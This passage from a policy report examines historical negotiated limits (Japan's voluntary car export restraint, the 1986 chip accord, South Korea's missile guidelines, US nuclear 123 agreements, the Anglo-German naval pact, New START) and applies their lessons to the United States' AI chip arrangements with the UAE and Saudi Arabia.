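MITI gave each carmaker a share of the total. Toyota's *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints*, part of the company's official history, says the shares were based on each company's exports in 1979 and 1980 and that MITI checked the figures every month. If the companies had agreed among themselves to sell less, they would have formed a cartel. Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, notes that allocation by MITI did not violate American antitrust law, and a senior MITI official had gone to Washington before the announcement to get the Justice Department's advice on this.

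The shares mattered because scarcity raises prices. Suppose Japanese companies sell 100,000 cars a year in the United States for $6,000 each, and each car costs them $5,500 to make and ship. Their profit is $50 million. A restraint then cuts sales to 80,000, and buyers bid the price up to $7,000. The companies earn $1,500 on each car, for a total of $120 million, more than double their earlier profit.

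If the United States had used a $1,000 tariff to get the same reduction, buyers would still have paid $7,000, but the Treasury would have collected $80 million and the companies' profit would have fallen to $40 million. Under the restraint, that $80 million, which economists call the quota rent, goes to whoever holds the right to sell the limited number of cars.

An exporter does not always gain. If buyers could easily switch to other cars and the price rose only to $6,100, profit would fall to $48 million. In this example, the price has to rise by more than $125 for the companies to gain. They also need their fixed shares, because at $7,000 each company would like to sell more cars, and if they all did, the price would fall.

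### Estimates of price, quality and profit

A limit on the number of cars also gives the exporter a reason to send better ones. If scarcity adds $1,000 to the price of every car, a $5,000 model goes up by 20 per cent but a $10,000 model by only 10 per cent, so buyers shift towards the expensive model. Feenstra tested this on 22 Japanese models. He used hedonic regression to estimate how much features such as length, weight and horsepower contribute to a car's price, and treated the predicted price as a measure of quality.

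Between 1980 and 1981 the average price of the Japanese cars rose by 19.8 per cent and their quality by 6 per cent, compared with 11.4 and 0.7 per cent for small American cars. The Japanese cars' price thus rose by 8.4 percentage points more and their quality by 5.3 points more, which fits Feenstra's conclusion that better quality accounted for about two thirds of the price increase after the restraint. He estimated the loss to American consumers at only about 3 per cent of their spending on Japanese cars.

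That method values an added feature at what buyers used to pay for it. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* argues that buyers valued the extra features at less than that, so upgrading offset less of the price rise than the first estimate implies. Someone who wanted a basic car but could find only a well-equipped one paid partly for features they did not want. The U.S. International Trade Commission found that subcompacts, the cheapest class, fell from 66.8 per cent of the four largest Japanese makers' American sales in 1980 to 48.4 per cent in 1984.

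The cost also rose as the American market recovered. Crandall (1987), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel*, predicted Japanese car prices from wages, interest rates, steel prices and the yen, based on how car prices had varied with them in 1976–80. Actual prices, adjusted for the mix of models and options, were $291 above the prediction in 1981 and about $2,400 above it in 1984. If exporters kept the full 1984 gap on 1.85 million cars, their rent that year was about $4.4 billion. However, dealers took some of it. The Commission reported that a Honda listed at $6,773 could cost as much as $9,000 at some dealerships.

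Crandall noted that his price estimates were well above others published by then. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, put the welfare cost at more than $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984. Atsumi reports that Feenstra later estimated the rent Americans paid abroad in the mid-1980s at $2.2 billion to $7.9 billion, a range that includes $4.4 billion. Crandall's figure depends heavily on whether Japanese companies would have passed the benefit of a weak yen on to American buyers.

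Ries (1993), in *Windfall Profits and Vertical Relationships*, studied how the share prices of seven Japanese carmakers and 69 suppliers responded to the 1981 restraint, and concluded that the carmakers' profits rose. Among the suppliers, only the large ones and those making specialised parts seem to have shared in the gain.

American carmakers gained too. Crandall estimated that the restraint raised the price of their cars by $750 to $1,000 in 1984–85. *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes, 1999) modelled the whole market through 1990. Atsumi reports that they estimated the restraint added about $10 billion to American companies' profits, with a standard error of about $7 billion. They put the country's net loss at nearly $3 billion, but the standard error was $7.5 billion, so the results do not reliably show a net loss. The evidence that the restraint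 moved money from buyers to carmakers is much stronger than the evidence on its total cost.

This distribution of gains and losses helps explain why the restraint lasted so long. Carmakers in both countries earned more, and MITI kept its new powers. Buyers paid higher prices, but they were not organised, and most could not have known what their car would otherwise have cost.

### Substitutes and new factories

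The car restraint worked because Japan was far ahead in small cars and no other country could quickly replace its exports. The American steel restraints of the 1980s covered many countries and were less effective. According to Crandall, when some steel exporters accepted limits, others sold more, and a few countries with no steel mills shipped steel to the United States. Steel imports had also jumped in 1984, which Crandall attributes to exporters expecting their quotas to depend on recent market shares. A state that expects a ceiling on chips has the same reason to buy early.

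Even with cars, some trade moved to makers and vehicles outside the car ceiling. Combined American sales of Volkswagen, Volvo, BMW and Saab rose by 45 per cent between 1982 and 1984. Toyota, short of cars to sell, put more effort into small trucks, which the ceiling did not cover, although they carried a 25 per cent duty.

Japanese companies also built factories in the United States, whose output did not count as exports. Honda started in 1982, and nearly every other Japanese carmaker followed within the decade. By the late 1980s exports were below the ceiling, and in 1993 the American factories made more cars than Japan sent to the United States. *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*, by American Compass, a group that favours industrial policy, counts this investment among the restraint's successes. But Honda had set up its American manufacturing subsidiary in 1978 and Nissan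 in 1980, so some of the factories would probably have been built without the restraint. The factories let Japanese companies sell more cars in America despite the ceiling, but they also gave the union what it had originally wanted, since it had asked the companies in 1980 to build there.

### The 20 per cent that nobody had promised

The semiconductor agreement of September 1986 was harder to administer. American chipmakers had accused Japanese companies of dumping (selling abroad below cost or below the home price) and complained that American companies could not sell enough in Japan. Under the agreement, the US government suspended its dumping cases on two kinds of memory chip, and the Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company based on its costs. Japan agreed to monitor chip export prices to the United States and other countries, so that companies could not dump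 chips in a place like Singapore for resale to American buyers.

The dispute over market access came from a confidential side letter, in which Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would grow from about 10 per cent to slightly above 20 per cent within five years. Japan considered that this could happen and welcomed it. American officials treated the sentence as a commitment. Japanese officials replied that they had only acknowledged the American industry's expectation, and that private Japanese companies decided which chips to buy.

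In March 1987 Reagan announced tariffs of 100 per cent on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, television sets and power tools, citing continued dumping in third countries and the lack of progress on foreign companies' sales in Japan. Washington lifted the tariffs related to dumping later that year, after prices rose, but kept those related to market access until the two governments made a new agreement in 1991. The new agreement openly included the 20 per cent figure but stated that it was not a guarantee. Foreign companies passed that figure in the last quarter of 1992.

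MITI could count cars leaving Japan and stop exports at the ceiling, but it could not order thousands of private purchasing departments to buy American chips, at least not openly. It also could not prove that market conditions explained a slow rise in the foreign share. The sanctions produced results, and some American negotiators concluded that only numerical targets worked with Japan. Japan drew the opposite lesson and resisted such targets in later trade talks.

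The agreement also raised prices for people who had no part in it. The European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade, that Japan's monitoring made chips more expensive for European buyers. Japan answered that its guidance to companies was not legally binding. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that the monitoring was an unlawful restriction on exports. It held that the guidance did not have to be binding, because the government had given companies strong enough incentives to comply. The panel rejected the Community's other claim, that Japan was favouring American suppliers, for lack of evidence. High memory prices also helped Samsung of South Korea, which the agreement did not bind, to expand.

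### Why the WTO barred voluntary restraints

GATT already let a country restrict imports in an emergency, but the country had to show that imports were seriously injuring its industry. It was also supposed to restrict all suppliers alike and offer them compensation, or face retaliation. A voluntary restraint avoided these conditions. The United States got its limit on Japanese cars after its own trade commission had refused to find the necessary injury, and the limit applied only to Japan. Japan had little reason to complain because it had agreed to the limit and its companies were earning the rent.

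The World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded GATT as the forum for trade rules in 1995. Under its Agreement on Safeguards, members may not "seek, take or maintain" voluntary export restraints or similar measures. The ban applies to both the state that asks for a restraint and the state that complies, and it covers export-price monitoring that protects an industry. Members also promised not to encourage companies to make equivalent private arrangements. They had four years to remove existing restraints, with an extra year for one that the European Union had negotiated on Japanese cars.

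To make the lawful route more attractive, the agreement generally lets a country use an emergency safeguard for up to three years without retaliation if imports have risen in absolute terms. The safeguard can be an import quota, which the exporting country may administer if both countries agree. So an exporting country can still lawfully administer a limit on its own exports, provided that the importing country first shows injury and accepts a time limit.

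Other negotiated limits are still used outside safeguards. Exporters can settle a dumping case by promising a minimum price. In a 2014 settlement with the United States, Mexico agreed to license its sugar exports up to a limit that depended on American needs. In 2018 South Korea accepted a steel quota of 70 per cent of its recent average exports to the United States to avoid a 25 per cent tariff, which Washington had justified on national security grounds. South Korea's steel industry association divided the quota among companies. In 2025 President Donald Trump cancelled the arrangement and imposed the tariff, although South Korea had kept to its quota.

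The safeguards ban concerns the protection of domestic industry. A state that limits AI chips for military reasons would rely on the security exceptions in trade law instead, though affected buyers might suspect it of also protecting its own AI companies.

### What this means for a limit on AI

Japan's record does not prove that self-administration caused its restraints to last. Japan was much stronger in 1907 than China had been in 1880, and by 1981 it was a rich ally that American politicians wanted to keep. A strong state is more likely to get the right to run its own limit, and its partner is more likely to treat it with care. Still, local administration let the Japanese government present a concession as its own policy, and it gave MITI and the carmakers something to lose if the restraint ended.

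Whether an AI limit would create similar supporters depends on who receives the rent. In the opening example, state B has a ceiling of 100,000 chips a year. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, but the ceiling makes companies in B willing to pay $40,000. If A's chipmaker raises its price to $40,000, it collects an extra $1 billion a year and B gets nothing for its restraint. If the chipmaker keeps its price at $30,000 and B's government hands out permits to buy, the companies that receive permits collect the $1 billion. They would then lobby to keep the ceiling, while companies without permits would lobby against it. The money would not satisfy an army that wanted the computing power for itself.

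American customs officers could count Japanese cars at their own ports, so they did not have to trust MITI's figures. Similarly, A could count chips as it shipped them. But if B promised to keep foreign AI models out of its police force, almost no one except its own officials could check whether it had done so. Self-administration is riskier in that case because the agency enforcing the limit may also be the one that wants to break it.

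B's companies could also respond as Japan's carmakers did. If a quota limited the number of chips, they could buy only the most powerful ones, or rent machines in another country, much as Honda could build cars in Ohio. A restraint on one recipient may also raise prices for its neighbours or divert their supplies, and they can complain or find another seller.

The senators who ended the Gentlemen's Agreement had never voted for it and were unsure what it contained, and Japan could not have fixed that by withholding passports more strictly. An AI limit that two governments settle in confidential letters would have the same weakness. Publishing the terms and the yearly figures would at least make it harder for a hostile legislator to claim that the other side was cheating.

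## Have agreed limits on missiles, warships and nuclear technology held?

Several of these limits have held for decades, mostly between allies. South Korea accepted a limit on the range of its missiles in 1979 and got American consent each time it wanted a higher one, until the two governments ended the limit in 2021. The United States also sells nuclear technology to more than twenty partners under conditions that restrict how they use it. Limits between rivals have held less well. Nazi Germany repudiated a cap on its navy after less than four years, and Russia shut out American nuclear inspectors more than three years before the treaty allowing inspections expired in February 2026.

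### South Korea's missiles

In September 1978 South Korea tested its first ballistic missile, which its engineers had adapted from the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft weapon. Seoul wanted more American technology, but Washington was wary of helping because South Korea had only recently given up a secret nuclear weapons programme. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, Seoul got technical assistance in 1979 in exchange for limiting its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a warhead of 500 kilograms. That range was enough to reach Pyongyang from near the border. The agreement had to limit warhead weight as well as range because the same rocket flies farther with a lighter warhead.

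The two governments revised the guidelines four times. Open Nuclear Network's *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines* gives the main ceilings:

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit |

In return for the 2001 increase, South Korea had to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. The later increases had more to do with North Korea. After North Korea sank the South Korean corvette Cheonan with a torpedo and shelled the island of Yeonpyeong in 2010, Seoul asked for a longer range so that it could strike back without relying on American forces (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). The payload limit was lifted after North Korea's sixth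 nuclear test, in 2017.

The limits also held back civilian work, because rockets that launch satellites use much of the same technology as long-range missiles. Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much* says the 2012 and 2017 revisions did nothing for South Korea's space programme. The two governments did not lift the restriction on solid-fuel space launchers until 2020.

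President Moon Jae-in announced the end of the guidelines at the White House in May 2021. Shephard Media's *Washington cancels Seoul's missile limits* quotes him calling the decision a "symbolic and substantive measure" that showed the alliance was solid. By then the limits prevented little that Washington still wanted to prevent. North Korea had tested missiles that could reach the United States, and a better-armed South Korea probably also suited American planners worried about China.

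South Korea appears to have waited for US permission before exceeding each missile limit. Outsiders cannot be certain, because the text of the guidelines was still classified when they ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*. South Korean engineers also worked on weapons that the limits did not cover. From 2001 the guidelines set no maximum range for cruise missiles with light warheads, and South Korea built some that could fly more than 1,000 kilometres.

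South Korea had strong reasons to comply. It depended on American troops for its defence and on American companies for much of its military technology, so building an illicit missile would have put far more at risk than the missile was worth. The United States also kept agreeing to higher limits as the threat grew. If the United States had still insisted on 180 kilometres after the attacks of 2010, South Korea might have stopped complying.

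### Selling reactors with conditions attached

The United States at first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Nephew, 2020) explains that a 1946 law banned all transfers abroad, and that the government withheld information even from Britain, its partner in building the atomic bomb. Britain and the Soviet Union nonetheless had nuclear weapons by 1953. President Dwight Eisenhower then proposed to share civilian technology on condition that recipients used it peacefully, and in 1954 Congress set out the terms in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress made those terms much stricter in 1978, partly because India had tested a nuclear device in 1974.

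Before an American company can sell state B a power reactor, the two governments must conclude a "123 agreement". B must place all its nuclear material, including any from other suppliers, under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which means declaring the material and letting the agency's inspectors measure it. B also promises not to use anything it receives for weapons or any other military purpose.

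B then needs American consent to pass the material or equipment to a third country. It also needs consent to enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily, or to reprocess used fuel, which separates out the plutonium. Both processes can make fuel for a reactor or explosive for a bomb. The conditions also cover what the reactor produces, so they apply to plutonium that did not exist at the time of the sale. The United States can give its consent in advance, as it did for reprocessing in Japan.

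Finally, if B explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards, the United States may demand everything back, but it would struggle to enforce that right. Used fuel is dangerously radioactive, and nobody can remove it without the host's cooperation. In 1975 American engineers flew the fuel out of a reactor at Dalat in South Vietnam shortly before North Vietnamese forces took the town, but a friendly government helped them. After Iran's revolution in 1979, the American-built research reactor stayed in Tehran. *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (Aftergood, 2015) lists both countries among former partners whose agreements lapsed.

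123 agreements set many limits but do not guarantee the recipient a minimum supply. They make exports lawful, but each export still needs a licence, and no one is obliged to sell a reactor. The United States and China reached an agreement in 1985, but American opposition kept it from operating until 1998. No American company has sold India a reactor since the US-India agreement took effect in 2008 (Arms Control Association, 2026).

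### The UAE's promise and the Saudi exception

In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) renounced enrichment and reprocessing altogether, which American law did not require. It kept the right to run reactors and import fuel for them. American officials called this the "gold standard". The UAE soon ordered four reactors from South Korea. Their design contained American technology, so the UAE needed the agreement even though no American company won the main contract.

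The UAE can also ask to revise the agreement if the United States gives a neighbour more permissive terms, which protects it from being the only country to accept such limits. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that an agreement with Saudi Arabia could now lead other countries to request similar treatment.

The American and Saudi energy ministers signed that agreement in July 2026. It allows enrichment if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. The initial limit would be 5 per cent uranium-235, about the level for ordinary reactor fuel, and could rise to 20 per cent after a further study. Enriching to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, the level bomb-makers prefer. The United States would not hand over centrifuge designs. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes one option, a plant that Americans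 would build and run on Saudi soil so that Saudi staff never handled the technology. Davenport also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study goes against it.

The checks are weaker too. In most of its recent agreements, the United States expects the recipient to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors follow up signs of undeclared work. The Saudi agreement instead has a special arrangement covering sites where the two countries cooperate. Inspectors can enter those sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. But the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, concludes that inspectors would probably have no right to visit a secret site elsewhere.

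Saudi Arabia has long argued that it could turn to China or Russia if Washington refuses, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. The Arms Control Association doubts that either would offer enrichment technology. Neither has yet, and Russia's state nuclear company makes money by selling fuel for the life of each reactor. A credible rival supplier would give Saudi Arabia a better bargaining position than it seems to have had.

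Nephew, a former State Department official, makes a better argument for flexibility. A country can revoke a promise never to enrich uranium, so he would rather relax the demand for that promise and rely on better inspections. The Saudi agreement relaxes the demand but doesn't give inspectors the wider access that would make up for it.

The US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement had not yet taken effect in early December 2026. The Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August for a review lasting 90 days of session. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reports that it will come into force after 14 December unless both chambers vote against it, and Trump could veto their resolution. The resolution's sponsors expected a Senate vote within days (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). Congressional aides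 thought the vote would be close but doubted that opponents could override a veto.

Saudi Arabia may not receive a reactor soon, and may first have to meet a condition that is not in the agreement it signed. On 23 July, after both ministers had signed, Trump announced that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that White House officials still insist on this condition, and that the incoming Democratic Congress could make the agreement hard to carry out.

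### What would a 123 agreement for AI contain?

An AI agreement modelled on nuclear supply agreements would attach conditions to chips for as long as the buyer kept them. The buyer would need permission to resell the chips, and perhaps to train a model above an agreed size, because training, like enrichment, can turn a civilian purchase into a more dangerous capability. The conditions could also cover models trained on the chips, just as nuclear agreements cover plutonium produced in a supplied reactor.

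The comparison between nuclear technology and AI has weak points. An inspector can measure enrichment from a sample, but no comparable test shows whether a model is for civilian use. Missing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying model weights does not, because the original stays where it was. The right of return might work better for chips, which are safe to handle and easy to ship. But chips lose their value within a few years, so a slow dispute over their return would favour the holder.

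### Germany's navy and the 35 per cent ratio

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919, allowed it a small navy and no submarines. In March 1935 Adolf Hitler announced that Germany would rearm regardless of the treaty, and told British ministers that he wanted a fleet 35 per cent as large as Britain's. Britain agreed in an exchange of notes that June. The ratio applied to the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets, so Germany's ceiling would rise if Britain built more ships. The ceiling at the time was roughly 420,000 tons, almost four times the 108,000 or so that Versailles had allowed in active service.

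Germany could also build submarines up to 45 per cent of the British tonnage, and up to 100 per cent if it decided circumstances required more. It had to discuss any increase above 45 per cent with Britain first, but Britain could not veto it.

Britain hoped to avoid another naval race like the one before 1914. A German fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's would leave the Royal Navy enough ships to face Japan as well, and British ministers thought that Germany would otherwise build without limit. The historian Joseph Maiolo argues that the Admiralty also wanted to steer Germany towards a conventional fleet of battleships, which the Royal Navy knew how to fight. But Britain had not obtained the consent of France, its partner in opposing German rearmament, and it had rewarded Germany for breaking the Treaty of Versailles.

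Hitler gave up very little in the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of British tonnage. German shipyards could not have reached that limit until the early 1940s. Germany's total tonnage was still well below it when war began in September 1939, but this is poor evidence of restraint, because Germany would have stayed below the limit without an agreement. A ceiling of 100,000 AI chips would be equally easy to accept for a country that could afford only 30,000.

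Germany cheated where a limit affected it. In 1937 it accepted a limit of 35,000 tons per battleship and agreed to exchange construction data with Britain. It declared the Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but the ship actually displaced nearly 42,000. The agreement did not provide for inspections, and British naval intelligence largely accepted the German figures.

In December 1938 Germany claimed its right to submarine tonnage equal to Britain's. The following month Hitler approved a building plan that would eventually have taken the navy past 35 per cent of British tonnage, and on 28 April 1939 he denounced the agreement in a speech. He blamed Britain's new guarantee to Poland, which he called encirclement. The notes that formed the agreement had described the ratio as permanent and contained no withdrawal clause. Britain protested, but it was already rearming and had no other penalty short of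 war.

### Two nuclear arsenals under the same ceiling

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set equal limits on their long-range nuclear forces. Each could deploy up to 700 missiles and bombers carrying up to 1,550 warheads, and could have up to 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. The treaty counted every bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, because neither side normally kept its bombers loaded. This made the warhead total less accurate but easier to check.

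Twice a year the two sides exchanged lists of their forces and where they were based. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side had to tell the other when it moved one between bases or took it out of service. Each could also make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the covered warheads. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

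Checking a few missiles can deter cheating on many. Suppose one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner has declared, and inspectors choose ten missiles at random each year. The chance that they miss every overloaded missile is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, in one year and about 12 per cent over two. Inspectors would be much less likely to catch a country that had overloaded only one or two missiles.

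The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under the New START treaty between 2011 and March 2020, when they paused them because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume, saying that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, accusing the West of helping Ukraine attack bases for Russia's nuclear bombers. His government said it would still keep to the numerical limits. The United States then stopped sending Russia most of the data on its nuclear forces.

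After that, neither side could be sure that the other was complying. Satellite images show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carries. The State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspections would have given American officials a better chance of settling the question.

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* notes that the lapse left the two countries without a bilateral framework for nuclear arms control. Each country can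 now add warheads without breaking an agreement and has no right to inspect the other.

### Relaxed, broken or expired

| Agreement | Why the limited state accepted | What it limited | How the other side checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile guidelines | American technology and protection | Range and payload | Flight tests and close military ties | The parties raised the limits, then ended them |
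| 123 agreements | Access to reactors and fuel | Use, transfer and processing of nuclear material | IAEA inspections | Many remain in force, while some have lapsed |
| Anglo-German agreement | British acceptance of a larger fleet | Tonnage | Mainly German declarations | Germany denounced it |
| New START | Equal limits on the other side | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Inspections, shared data and satellites | Russia suspended it, and it later expired |

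Parties relax a limit when they agree to change it before the restricted state exceeds it. South Korea's 800-kilometre missiles complied with the guidelines because Washington had already accepted the new figure. Germany's extra submarines were also lawful, since the notes of 1935 allowed for them. But Germany broke a limit still in force when it built the Bismarck. Russia broke its duty under New START to admit inspectors, whether or not it ever exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. That limit ended when the treaty expired, which was not a violation by either side.

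South Korea complied and Germany did not, although both had agreed to clear numbers. South Korea stood to lose an ally's protection if it cheated, while Hitler was preparing for a war in which British goodwill would be worthless. Good inspections did not guarantee that limits would hold either. New START's checks on deployed warheads were by far the most thorough that either the United States or Russia had accepted, but they depended on Russia's continued willingness to admit inspectors. Two rivals that agreed to limit military AI would be closer to the position of the United States and Russia, and a dispute over something else could end their inspections too.

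Exit clauses mattered less than one might expect. New START let either side withdraw with three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia instead suspended its participation, which the treaty did not provide for, and so kept open the possibility of returning. Germany left its naval agreement with Britain although it had no right to do so. The revision clause in the UAE's nuclear agreement with the United States is more useful because it lets a dissatisfied partner ask for revised terms before it considers leaving.

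But relaxing a limit can harm other states even when it suits both parties. If the UAE asks for the terms that Saudi Arabia received and Washington agrees, the UAE's renunciation of enrichment will end without a breach, but its neighbours will still have to worry about any centrifuges it builds.

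## What do the United States' AI agreements with the Gulf states limit?

The agreements mainly restrict which Gulf companies may receive advanced American AI chips and set rules for how those companies must guard them. Washington has also capped the number of chips for Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but from July 2026 until 6 April 2027 the main AI company in the UAE may import as many as it can buy. No published text guarantees any Gulf state a minimum supply.

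### What the two governments published

The United States and the UAE announced their AI Acceleration Partnership in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The official text, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, has four short paragraphs. The United States "will facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including a 1-gigawatt data centre, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The data centre is part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and must meet "robust US security standards" that the text does not list. The two governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days.

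The copy on the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs website has the same wording. It does not specify a number of chips, an end date or a procedure for settling disputes.

Neither government has published the wording of the main Emirati commitments, which appear only in statements about the agreement. The White House, quoted in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL, said the UAE had promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The UAE would also bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and prevent diversion, the transfer of technology to someone the supplier has not approved. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) adds that the computing power is only for approved cloud providers and American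 hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The governments would tighten "know-your-customer" checks, which establish who is really behind an order.

The investment promise is hard to measure without that wording. If the UAE completes 1 gigawatt at home, it has to support at least 1 gigawatt in the United States. But the White House summary doesn't specify how soon the American capacity has to follow, or whether lending a tenth of the cost of an American data centre counts as financing all of it. The planned capacity in the UAE is also uncertain. In May 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) gave a figure of 200 megawatts for 2026. The UAE embassy in Washington now gives 500 megawatts.

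In the United States, Core42, an Emirati cloud company, is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Those investments may pay for far more computing, but nobody has explained how to count them. Matching makes each new data centre more expensive but does not restrict what the UAE does with its chips, and the added cost matters less to Abu Dhabi than it would to a poorer state.

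### The figure of 500,000 chips a year

The best-known figure for the US-UAE agreement comes from unnamed sources, who told Reuters that the UAE could be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that 20 per cent, or 100,000 chips a year, would go to G42, the state-backed company that is building the Abu Dhabi campus and owns Core42. The other 400,000 would go mainly to American companies.

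The figure of 500,000 chips a year is plausible for a project of this size, but that does not show that the governments agreed to it. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, calculated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as The National (2025) reported. At 500,000 a year, the UAE would fill the campus in five years. The United States later approved much smaller quantities.

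### From announcement to delivery

In late July 2025, more than two months after the announcement, Al Otaiba said that officials were still working "to get chips moving" (The National, 2025). American operators received licences first. In November, Microsoft disclosed that the Commerce Department had licensed it in September to ship Nvidia GB300 chips to the UAE, equivalent to 60,400 of the older A100s. The figure comes from Microsoft because the department generally keeps individual licences confidential.

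The US Department of Commerce made an exception on 19 November 2025, announcing in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not describe.

This limit was real but imprecise. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that carries two AI processors, so 35,000 could mean 35,000 processors or 70,000. If it means 35,000 processors, and each needs about 2 kilowatts as in Heim's calculation, G42's allowance would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity.

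The working group that the governments had promised to set up within 30 days held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, ten months after the announcement. Afterwards the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). In May Al Otaiba confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which gives no quantity. He presumably meant the first batch under the partnership, since Microsoft was already running Nvidia chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration.

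### The July 2026 exemption

On 10 July 2026 BIS, the US export-control agency, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites the UAE's support for the United States in the war with Iran, as well as its export controls. The move would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips sent to the UAE, but BIS kept it for advanced AI chips unless the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved buyers.

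The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. MGX is not on the list. BIS said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that each transaction still needs a licence. Any other company can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days.

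The rule sets no limit on quantity, so G42 now has a deadline instead of a ceiling of 35,000 chips. The agencies on the list include the UAE's armed forces, so the United States evidently did not insist on civilian use. Approved buyers must still obey general US restrictions on dangerous uses and users, such as those on weapons of mass destruction.

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake or putting the most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report from September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling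 a majority stake.

Becoming American would damage part of G42's business. The company offers other governments "sovereign AI", meaning computing power they can use without coming under a foreign country's laws. An American G42 could no longer offer this, because American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its current status rather than restructure the company.

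The exemption was still in force in early December 2026. On 15 November, the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which several countries agreed on which AI technologies they need to protect from theft and illicit transfer (The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026)).

### Inside the Regulated Technology Environment

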